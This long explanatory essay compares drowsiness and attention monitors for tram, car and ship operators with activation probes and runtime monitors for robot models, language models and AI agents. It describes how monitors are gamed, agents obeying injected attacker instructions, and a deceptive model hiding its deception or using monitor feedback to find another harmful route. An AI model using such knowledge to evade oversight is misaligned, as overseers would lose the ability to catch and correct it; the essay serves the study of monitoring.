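Guardian acts on an inferred state, drowsiness, while the automatic brake acts on a dangerous action, driving too fast towards a curve. The brake would respond in the same way whether the driver was asleep, confused or reckless.

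Ignoring the cause helps when an action has many possible causes. Nine days before the crash, another driver confused the two gaps between the tunnels, braked late and entered the same curve at more than 45 km/h, close to the speed at which a tram tips over. RAIB does not attribute that incident to sleepiness. Of 59 Croydon drivers who answered its questionnaire, 21 said they had missed their usual braking point in these tunnels, and nine of them had needed the emergency brake. Even a perfect drowsiness monitor would not have detected these mistakes if the driver was wide awake.

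Speed is also easy to measure, and at this curve dangerous speeds were far above normal ones. RAIB examined 88,292 tram passages over about 22 months. Only two, the crash and the incident nine days earlier, came near overturning speed. Another 117 were clearly above the permitted speed, nearly all by no more than 7 km/h. A threshold between the two groups would have caught both dangerous cases with no false alarms. Scores for drowsy and alert drivers overlap much more, so no threshold separates them as well.

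Main-line railways have used this approach for longer. In 2015, two drivers who had not had enough rest passed red signals near Reading after long night shifts. Automatic brakes stopped both trains, and nobody was hurt.

Stewart's letter explains why the tramway did not also connect Guardian to the brakes. Guardian's manufacturer advised against it, and the device lacked the safety rating needed to certify the combined system. The tramway also worried about false alarms on city streets, where a driver who stares ahead for a long time may be watching for pedestrians. Unnecessary braking is itself dangerous. Emergency braking after driver errors was the largest source of harm to passengers on the network.

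But automatic braking covers only dangers that engineers identified in advance. In the tramway's estimates, attached to Stewart's letter, overturning accounts for about 9% of the expected harm from the accidents listed, and collisions with people and road vehicles for about 84%. A beacon before a curve cannot protect a pedestrian who steps out in front of a drowsy driver somewhere else, but a camera might, because it monitors the driver along the whole route.

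Brakes that respond to actions can also fail. In June 2026, a commuter train in Wellington, New Zealand, passed a red signal and hit a concrete block at 33 km/h. News Wire's *Khandallah train crash interim report, red signal passed and brake trip failed* (2026) reports that a trackside device meant to trip the brakes did not engage. The emergency brake came on in the same second that the train passed the signal, too late to prevent the collision. Investigators have not yet explained the failure.

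AI developers can choose between the same two approaches, though this comparison is an inference from the tram case. A deception probe responds to a model's inferred internal state, while a rule that stops an agent from deleting a customer database without a person's approval responds to the action itself. The rule works whether the agent is lying, mistaken or obeying a malicious instruction. But it protects only what its designers thought to include, and many harmful actions have no equivalent of a speed limit; for example, an email that deceives a customer may look exactly like an honest one.

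### What a warning does for a drowsy driver

Without an automatic brake, safety depends on what drivers do after a warning. In *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures*, Gaspar and colleagues (2017) tested this with 72 people aged 21 to 32 in a realistic driving simulator. Each person drove for 45 minutes on two nights, once late at night and once in the early morning, after at least 15 hours awake. Every six seconds, a computer assessed from their driving whether they were drowsy.

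Of the 72 drivers, 48 received warnings and 24 did not. Half of the warned drivers had a single type of alert, such as a coffee-cup symbol with a two-tone chime. The other half had a three-stage alert that began with a single beep. If the driver stayed drowsy, the system moved to the two-tone chime and then to a loud beep that repeated for about three seconds. Some drivers in each half received seat vibrations in addition to the symbol and sounds or instead of them.

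Drivers who received warnings drifted out of their lane less often while drowsy, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also held a significantly steadier position in the lane. Staged warnings worked better than single ones, mainly in the early morning, when drivers were sleepiest. The type of warning (sound, vibration or both) made no clear difference. The staged version also ended with a more alarming signal, so its advantage may have come from urgency rather than the gradual build-up. The drivers without warnings came from an earlier round of the experiment, so comparing them with the warned drivers gives somewhat weaker evidence than a comparison within a single randomised group.

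Gaspar and colleagues showed that warnings can improve driving for up to 45 minutes, but not that they restore alertness, because the drivers did not feel significantly less sleepy. They cite a 2000 study by Fairclough and van Winsum in which visual warnings also improved lane-keeping. In a 2001 study by Grace and Steward, lights and a tone improved driving and reduced reported drowsiness over four-hour drives. The recorded messages in the 42-hour experiment by Dinges and colleagues had at most a brief effect, but the men in that experiment were probably much sleepier. Warnings may therefore work best early on, while a driver can still make up for sleepiness with effort.

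A warning cannot remove the need for sleep. In discussing the tram driver's short nights, RAIB notes that people can recover from a sleep debt only by sleeping more. The best use of the time a warning gains is therefore to reach a place to stop. Gaspar and colleagues say that longer experiments should test whether warnings persuade drivers to do so. The American truck trial suggests that warnings often do not.

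The Croydon tram operator used Guardian's alert records to redesign drivers' schedules. Stewart reports that the system recorded 382 fatigue events in the 11 months to February 2019 and 167 in the ten months from April 2019, after the new schedules came in, which is about half the monthly rate. The figures come from the operator and have no comparison group, but changing schedules at least addresses the cause of drowsiness, which an alarm cannot do.

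### Earlier alarms and more false ones

Warning people earlier usually means warning them on weaker evidence. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured this trade-off on real roads. They studied takeovers, in which a driver takes back control from a system that steers and regulates speed. Their model predicts takeovers, not drowsiness, from measurements such as how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead.

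They tested the model on 308 takeovers and 1,268 comparison episodes in which the system stayed on. Each episode lasted up to three seconds. They set the alarm threshold to aim for three different false-alarm rates:

| Target false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 second early | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33% | 20% | 1 second |
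| 5% | 5.3% | 48% | 29% | 1.25 seconds |
| 10% | 11.6% | 58% | 38% | 1.25 seconds |

Raising the target from 2% to 10% gave 57 more detections at least a second early, but also 118 more false alarms. There would probably be more false alarms for each extra early detection on the road, where takeovers are presumably much rarer than in the test, where they made up about a fifth of the episodes. The rates apply to these short episodes, so they do not show how many false alarms a driver would hear in an hour.

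A detection rate that ignores timing can also be misleading. At the 2% target, the model detected a third of takeovers, but it gave at least a second's notice for only a fifth. A second would have been far too short at Sandilands, where a driver needed at least 3.5 seconds' warning to keep the tram upright using the emergency brake. Wang and Zhou also found that danger often grows after a driver takes over. When drivers braked or had just been braking, the average time left before a collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Designers therefore have to allow time for detection, the driver's reaction and the vehicle's response.

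### From advice to a safe stop

A monitor does not have to choose between silence and an emergency stop. The Croydon tramway uses several responses of increasing strength:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Tram is 3 km/h over the speed limit | Advice to the driver on a display in the cab |
| Camera detects signs of drowsiness or distraction | Alarm, then a vibrating seat |
| Tram passes a beacon too fast | Full ordinary braking to a controlled stop |
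| Driver releases the handle | Four-second alarm, then emergency braking |

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that the response would then prevent, and C the harm it would cause if there were no danger. The response does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

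p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary chime does 1 unit of harm and a useful one prevents 99. The chime is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1%. Standing passengers may fall when a tram stops automatically, so suppose an unnecessary stop does 50 units of harm and a useful one prevents 450. The stop is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. If the monitor estimates a 5% probability of danger, it should therefore sound the chime but not brake.

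The best response also depends on how much time is left. Far from the curve, a chime may prevent the accident because the driver still has time to react. In the last three seconds, a chime does almost nothing to prevent it, and only the emergency brake can help. Acting earlier allows gentler braking. The ordinary brake needed about 80 metres more than the emergency brake to keep the tram upright, but it slows the tram less than half as sharply.

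Slowing down can be a useful step between an alarm and a stop, because it gives the driver more time and reduces the damage in any collision. A full stop is safe only in a suitable place. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver has fallen asleep may cause another crash, so it may need to keep steering until it reaches the hard shoulder.

A system that monitors an AI agent could have a similar range of responses. On weak evidence of trouble, it might record the agent's next steps for review. On stronger evidence, it might remove the agent's permission to delete files or send money but let it continue reading, which resembles slowing down. A complete stop also needs planning, because an agent halted while moving a database could leave half of the records in each place. To stop safely, the agent might first finish or reverse the transfer.

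## Robot and language models: raising the alarm before failure

At Croydon, braking after a certain point could not have kept the tram upright. A robot arm often passes a similar point during a task. It can correct a poor grip on a pot, but not after the pot has rolled out of reach. Researchers have recently built activation probes designed to warn before that point.

The probes monitor vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove" and output the robot arm's next movements. Developers build these models by further training models that process images and text, so a linear probe works on them much as it does on a chatbot.

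### Covering the robot's camera

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated household tasks. The model attempted each task 20 times with normal images and 20 times with a black rectangle over part of the view. The rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Like sleep deprivation in the 1998 PERCLOS experiment, the rectangle made failures more common without relying on the probe.

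Software recorded each failed attempt as going wrong at the first of three events: the gripper closed on the wrong object, the arm dropped something, or the arm got hardly any closer to its target over 25 steps. If none of these happened, it used the time of the timeout, which can come long after a task has become hopeless. Nobody checked the recorded times by hand.

The probe used activations from layer 16 of 32. Within failed attempts, it separated the last 15 steps before the failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Measuring how much the model's actions vary when the image changes slightly, which requires no activations, did no better than guessing. But the probe's training and test attempts started from the same object positions, so it may partly have learned those particular scenes. Shifting the image around instead of covering part of it lowered the AUROC to 0.689.

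The probe also gave many warnings. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps with normal images scored above it, and a warning required two such steps in a row. This produced 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the model often failed with normal images too. Mahato and Ren did not report what share of failures the warnings caught.

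The lead times also call for caution, because a monitor that warns often enough will always seem to give plenty of notice. In an exploratory test with the camera partly covered, the arm received a neutral command during each warning, and the reported lead time was 182 steps, although the researchers had trained the probe to recognise only the last 20 steps before a failure. The probe gave about ten warnings per attempt, so an early one may have had nothing to do with the eventual failure. A much cruder probe, with an AUROC of only 0.572 in the same test, had a lead time of 430 steps.

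### Predicting failure on unfamiliar tasks

An earlier method, *SAFE* (2025), had a harder test because its probes had to predict failures on tasks that were not in their training data. The better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation and 0.64 on a real robot. For OpenVLA alone, the average was 0.73. These figures are not directly comparable with Mahato and Ren's 0.972, because SAFE predicts whether an attempt will fail, while their method predicts which steps come just before the failure.

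In one of the simulators, successful attempts end early and failed ones run until the time limit, so elapsed time alone could separate them perfectly. SAFE removed this shortcut by comparing all attempts at a task after the same number of steps. Its researchers also watched videos of failed attempts and marked when a person should have taken over. With one robot model, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm has barely moved by then, so the probe was probably detecting a starting position that the model handles badly. This is still useful, as is testing a driver before departure, but it does not detect a mistake in progress.

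SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the steps after the mistake, so a probe can learn what a spilled pot looks like instead of what precedes a spill. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their probe only on the steps up to the failure. On their largest set of tasks, other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. On a real robot, though, their probe was barely better than SAFE.

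Podolinsky and colleagues also set the threshold to meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. Their method gives no threshold if the data cannot support both. With a false-alarm target of 25%, it produced a threshold in 8 of the 14 runs. In those eight runs, the probe caught 64.5% of failures in time on familiar tasks and raised false alarms in 12.4% of successful attempts. On unfamiliar tasks, it caught 49.2% of failures in time and raised false alarms in 22.7% of successful attempts.

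These methods all need recordings of failures, which are dangerous or expensive to produce on some robots. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor trained only on successful attempts. It raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the model's proposed actions are also unusually uncertain. Because it requires both signs, it doesn't raise an alarm every time the robot meets something new that it can handle.

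### Finding the point of no return

An alarm before the recorded failure may still come too late for the robot to recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore estimated when recovery became impossible. They returned the simulator to saved moments from OpenVLA's failed attempts and had the model retry four times from each. The point of no return was the earliest tested moment for which retries from that moment and all later ones practically never succeeded.

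The table shows how their probe performed at three thresholds. The last column assumes 20 steps per second, the rate at which Podolinsky and colleagues ran their simulated robot.

| Threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead time | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps | 8 |
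| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps | 3.5 |

At higher thresholds, there were fewer timely warnings, and they came later. A person watching the robot might be able to step in with nine seconds' warning, but probably not with 3.5. The middle row is close to what Podolinsky and colleagues found on unfamiliar tasks, although they defined failure differently.

Here too, the number of false alarms per caught failure depends on how often failures occur. OpenVLA failed in about half of its attempts. If a robot failed at one task in 100 and the probe's error rates stayed the same, the middle threshold would give about 45 false alarms for every failure it caught in time.

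Sudden jumps in the predicted risk were of little use, because 83% of them came after recovery had become very unlikely. A gradual rise was more informative, as with drivers' eyelid closure.

The point of no return is an estimate based on only four tries, and some tries that began late failed because the time limit was near. It also applies only to this model, since a person or a better model might still have completed the task after that point.

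### Why robots are the closest match to drivers

Robot failure resembles drowsy driving more closely than the other AI cases do. Anyone can see whether a robot has put a pot on the stove, so researchers can check a probe against the outcome without determining what the model believed. The robot model also gains nothing from hiding a coming failure, whereas a deceptive model might gain from hiding its deception. There is often a last moment when someone can still intervene, which gives lead time a clear meaning.

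The analogy between drowsiness and robot failure is not exact. Drowsiness affects everything a driver does, while a robot model may fail at one task and do the next one perfectly. A robot probe therefore predicts a particular failure more than it detects a general condition.

### Where a company can stop a language model

A probe on a language model can raise an alarm at several points. Waiting gives the probe more evidence but leaves less time to prevent harm.

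A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) stores a summary of the prompt's activations at this stage, then adds the activations for each new token. An alarm at this stage can stop the reply before the user sees any of it. But the evidence so far is about the request, and the model might have refused a harmful request anyway or given a harmful answer to a harmless one. *Kelp* (2025) reports that the first harmful word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of the samples it examined, so the clearest evidence usually arrives partway through a reply.

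During generation, the probe can update its score with every token, as the one in Claude's cascade does. *TRACE* (2026) combines the scores into a running risk:

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

Here q₁ to qₜ are the risks assigned to each token so far, and the system can stop the reply when R reaches a threshold. R can never fall, so small errors add up. If a probe wrongly gave every token in a harmless reply a risk of 0.1%, R would pass 50% after about 700 tokens. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a simpler rule that stops the reply after a chosen number of harmful tokens. A higher number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

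How much of the reply the company can still withhold after an alarm at this stage depends on when it displays the text. It can withhold the whole reply if it waits for the model to finish before showing anything, but if it shows each word immediately, the user has already read the beginning. A company could compromise by displaying the text a few sentences late.

An AI agent acts by writing a tool call, such as a command to send an email, which other software carries out. This gives a monitor another chance to stop the action. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the monitor's task at this point as judging the proposed action, given everything the agent has done so far, before the software executes it. The monitor has to check the call itself because a model can refuse in words while still making a prohibited call (*PRISM*, 2026).

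Probes can also give a warning before the agent has written the call, but they may detect the wrong thing. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a probe flagged all 141 unsafe actions in advance, but it had mostly learned to detect whether an agent had seen an attacker's instructions, not whether it would obey them. Among agents that had seen such instructions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.672. Stopping all of these agents would have prevented the 141 unsafe actions but also interrupted 99 agents that would have behaved safely. A drowsiness monitor that only checked whether it was night would have the same fault. Retraining the probe only on exposed agents raised its AUROC to as much as 0.853, so the activations did contain some evidence of what the agent would do.

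Raising the alarm before an action is carried out matters most when nobody can reverse the action. A company can't take back an email that someone has read, and it may never recover a payment to a criminal, so the software should wait for the monitor's result before taking such actions. The wait can be short. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe needed 0.12 milliseconds, while each set of robot movements took 400. An alarm a minute late may still be good enough when the company can undo the action, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or replacing a reply that nobody has read.

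### What to do after an alarm

As with drowsy drivers, the response can be mild or drastic. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes using probe scores to allow a tool call, send it for review or block it. Each response has a different cost when the alarm is false:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The user gets no help with a legitimate task |
| Pause and let the model try again | A delay and some extra computing |
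| Ask a person | A longer delay, and less attention for real alarms |
| Hand over to another model | Extra computing, and the new model may do the task worse |
| Alter the activations | A correct answer or action may become wrong |

Trying again can take very little time or effort. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a check on coding agents that blocks faulty tool calls before they run and tells the agent what is wrong. The same response would work with an activation probe, though this check is not one. The check typically took 21.5 milliseconds, and in a live test the agent's first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases. The explanation helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but an agent trying to cause harm might use it to find another way to do so.

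Asking a person is safer when the action is irreversible and the person has time to check it, but many unnecessary requests can cause alert fatigue. Handing over to another model avoids this problem. It resembles the second stage of a cascade, except that the new model takes over the work instead of only judging it.

Altering the activations is the riskiest response because its mistakes are hard to notice. In the word-pair experiments by Ravulapalli and colleagues, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average across eight models. But depending on the model, only 64% to 97% of the answers that had been right stayed right. Let a be the share of answers that are already right, r the share of wrong answers that the method corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. It helps overall only if:

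(1 − a)r > ad

Suppose a probe corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. A model that is right half the time gains 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, but one that is right 90% of the time loses 1.5. The probe therefore has to be more accurate for a better model before anyone should let it change answers.

The best response also depends on what is going wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong destination. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, its top three guesses included the right type 56% to 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for always guessing the three most common types. This accuracy is a weak basis for choosing a response automatically. In one demonstration, the system paused a simulated arm that was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment, moved the gripper towards the right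 one, then let the model finish the task, which it did successfully. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work.

### When pausing is safe

Software can usually pause a model between two steps without changing it, which is impossible with a driver at 100 km/h. A company can also copy a model together with its conversation and run it again from the same point. It could therefore check an alarm by letting several copies of a suspicious agent continue in a sealed test environment, where their actions have no real effects, and counting how many go on to do harm. Rogers and colleagues did something similar when they ran about 3,500 continuations from saved moments. A drowsiness alarm can't be checked this way because no one can return a driver to the moment before a microsleep.

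But copying the model doesn't copy its surroundings. Researchers can reset a dropped pot to the robot's gripper in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen. An agent's copies in a test environment may also behave differently than they would outside it, because they may encounter different files, prices or replies.

Pausing is harmful when the situation gets worse while the model waits. A robot that freezes while helping a patient stand may let them fall, and one that stops with a pan over a flame may start a fire. An agent shutting an intruder out of a network gives the intruder more time if it stops to ask for approval. Even a chatbot can do harm by waiting if someone asks how to help a person who is choking.

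In such cases, the system needs a safe action to fall back on, such as lowering the patient into a chair or turning off the flame. Mahato and Ren point out that sending a neutral command, repeating the last action or ending the attempt does not recover the task. Designers have to prepare and test the fallback before the robot or agent starts work, because there may be only a few seconds to use it once the alarm sounds.

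## Autopilot and ship bridge alarms: when the monitored person can defeat the monitor

A driver who can satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention gains time to read messages, whereas a robot model has nothing to gain by hiding a coming failure. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and the watch alarm on a ship's bridge both require the person on duty to show at intervals that they are still doing the job. Investigators have found people who met this requirement while inattentive, and others who slept because someone had switched the alarm off.

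### A hand on the wheel

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. For years Tesla checked this with a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe how the check worked in a 2020 Model 3. A hand resting on the wheel did not register unless it moved the wheel slightly. Turning a small dial on the wheel also counted. If the car detected neither, it began a series of alerts:

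| Stage | Signal | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey icon, written message and flashing blue light, no sound | Up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing and one short tone | Up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | Two short tones | Moves on quickly to stage 4 |
| 4 | Large red icon and continuous tone; the car slows down | Autosteer stays off for the rest of the trip |

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 760 metres during the longest versions of the first two stages.

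The torque check gave false alarms and could miss distracted drivers. In about half the alerts that went no further than stage 1, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert began. A driver could also pass the check while looking at a phone, because a person can move the wheel without watching the road.

### Crashes that the check did not prevent

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in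 its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. The agency also had records of the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

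According to NHTSA, these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". This is strong evidence that inattentive drivers could pass the check, because the agency judged attention from the crash itself, not from the torque sensor. It does not show how often they passed, since nobody reviewed the millions of trips that ended safely. Tesla's data could not supply a reliable crash rate either. The company mostly heard about crashes that set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

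Another 55 crashes followed an apparently accidental override. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. Drivers satisfied the monitor by turning the wheel slightly, but a firmer turn cancelled Autosteer, so an inattentive driver could easily cancel it without noticing.

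### The recall and the inquiry into the recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. It says Autosteer already had several controls to check this, but that in certain circumstances they "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla added that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* nevertheless describes the agency's analysis as in line with Tesla's conclusion. Both agreed that the controls could be insufficient, but Tesla wrote of misuse by drivers, while NHTSA also blamed a design that made the misuse foreseeable.

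The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warning text in some models. It also made the checks stricter just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways. Drivers could choose a new setting in which overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control. Drivers would lose Autopilot for a week if the system forced them out of it three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available. Tesla had by then added the camera to its monitoring, so cars with one no longer relied on steering torque alone.

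Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, including nine frontal collisions and five involving apparent accidental overrides. We can't tell from this count whether crashes became rarer without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. In a more telling test at the agency's research centre, testers obscured the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began. The new override setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

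By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures only how widely Tesla distributed the update. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the update's effectiveness.

Scrutiny has since moved to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws while using the system. That inquiry concerns the car's driving more than the driver's attention. But in September 2026, a member of Congress asked NHTSA to act on 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US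 Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the lawmaker also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. Tesla has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, and a short clip may end before an alarm sounds, but they suggest the problem continued after the recall.

### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 reminders

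Mueller and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent 14 people a 2020 Model 3 each and filmed them for a month. None of the volunteers had used a system like Autopilot before. The cars had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor drivers. The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

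| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Times a driver lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip | 9 | 1 |

Drivers might have been learning to comply, since escalated warnings fell by 64% and the silent stage 1 reminder ended about 0.4 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Or they might have been learning to do the minimum the system required. From ten seconds before each stage 1 reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended than they had in week 1.

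Combining two rows of the table helps to separate these explanations. Reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while those that began with a hand on it fell from about 210 to 140. The drivers had apparently learned to move the wheel enough to avoid unnecessary reminders, but also to let go of it until the next reminder came.

It is harder to say whether the drivers paid less attention to the road. Around stage 1 reminders, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display. But they looked at the display 8 points less, so the total time with their eyes on the road changed little. The researchers analysed behaviour only around reminders, not over whole trips, and could not code the drivers' glances in about a third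 of the stage 1 cases, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The volunteers were also getting used to a new car, and there was no comparison group driving without reminders.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that drivers will learn to nudge the wheel if the system counts a nudge as attention. Mueller thinks the reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but wants safeguards to ensure that the change makes drivers more attentive. The results support both views, since drivers clearly responded to the consequences the system imposed. Designers can therefore influence what drivers learn by choosing which behaviour the system rewards.

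### Looking at the road, or towards it

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to satisfy than a torque sensor, because the driver at least has to face forward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, examined such a camera after two fatal crashes in 2024. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In each crash, the car hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

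NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in driver monitoring. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for distraction alerts, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The camera also could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, such as a phone.

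A hypothetical example shows why the first weakness matters. Suppose an alert sounds after a driver looks away for five unbroken seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second will look away 90% of the time without triggering it. If the system also had an alert for looking away for more than 10 of the last 30 seconds, the same driver would trigger it after 11 seconds. This second rule adds up glances over a window, much as PERCLOS adds up eyelid closure. The NTSB also calls for monitors that evaluate glances over a longer period.

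Drivers could learn the second rule too, but to satisfy it they would have to face the road at least two-thirds of the time, which is much closer to what the designers want. A check that people can game is therefore still useful if the easiest way to pass it is to do most of the job. The phone problem remains, because a driver can face the road without noticing what is on it.

### The button on the bridge

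A ship's officer may spend four hours of the night alone in a dark, warm room with little to do. The bridge navigational watch alarm system requires the officer to press a button or otherwise show activity at regular intervals. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 performance standard, the master sets the interval to between 3 and 12 minutes. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it. After a further 90 seconds, or up to three minutes on larger ships, a third alarm calls other crew members.

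At the longest setting, someone else therefore hears an alarm 12.5 minutes after the officer's last response. A ship moving at 8 knots covers about 3 kilometres in that time. This delay would be far too long in a car but is often short enough in open water, and the alarm alerts someone who isn't the one falling asleep.

On 13 October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit fell asleep in a chair on the bridge after sending a crew member on a safety round. The ship had entered a shipping lane off Sweden at 05:05. When the master came to the bridge at 06:50, the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading towards the Danish coast. The watch alarm was off, but the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (MSIU, 2025), by Malta's marine safety investigators, records that other alarms were ringing when the master found the officer asleep. Noise on the bridge had evidently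 failed to wake him, so the useful stage of the watch alarm would have been the one that sounds elsewhere on the ship.

The Kairit's master corrected the course in time, but the BBC Marmara ran aground off Scotland in 2021 after its officer fell asleep, and the impact tore open part of the bow. According to *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara*, from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the ship had been sailing without a lookout or a working watch alarm. Crew members considered the alarm "an inconvenient distraction" and often disabled it, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk*. The ship's records listed a lookout on duty when there was none.

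Such cases recur in accident investigations. International rules first made watch alarms compulsory in 2009, and MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions and groundings since then. In 20 of them, an officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, someone had disabled the alarm, or both. The count does not separate the two problems. It also leaves out ships that an alarm saved, since ships that avoid accidents are rarely investigated.

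Even a working alarm shows only that someone can respond. On the Lysblink Seaways, the watch alarm was off, but a radar alarm sounded every six minutes. Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum* reports that the officer, who had drunk half a litre of rum, was able to reset it. The ship ran aground and had to be scrapped.

### Overriding, evading and falling asleep

The torque sensor, Ford's camera and the bridge button all check a proxy, an observable action that usually accompanies attention. Drowsiness monitors also rely on proxies, but some proxies are easier to produce on purpose than others. A driver can move the wheel without paying attention. Slow eyelid closure is much harder to fake or suppress for hours, and most drivers don't know their PERCLOS.

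Drivers can legitimately override a monitor by switching Autopilot off and steering, or by muting a drowsiness warning in the way EU law allows. The designers provided for both, and the drivers know what protection they have lost. Evasion means defeating the check while keeping the benefit it was supposed to guard, for example by leaving Autopilot on and giving it a false sign of attention. A useful test is whether the people relying on the monitor know that it is no longer working. The BBC Marmara's crew fails this test, because the owners and inspectors reading the ship's records would have believed that someone was keeping a lookout.

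Deliberate evasion can be hard to distinguish from forgetfulness. A master may turn off the watch alarm in port, where this puts nobody at risk, and everyone may then forget to turn it back on at departure. The ship is just as unprotected as if someone had meant to evade the alarm. Investigators often can't establish which happened, so a safe design has to deal with both.

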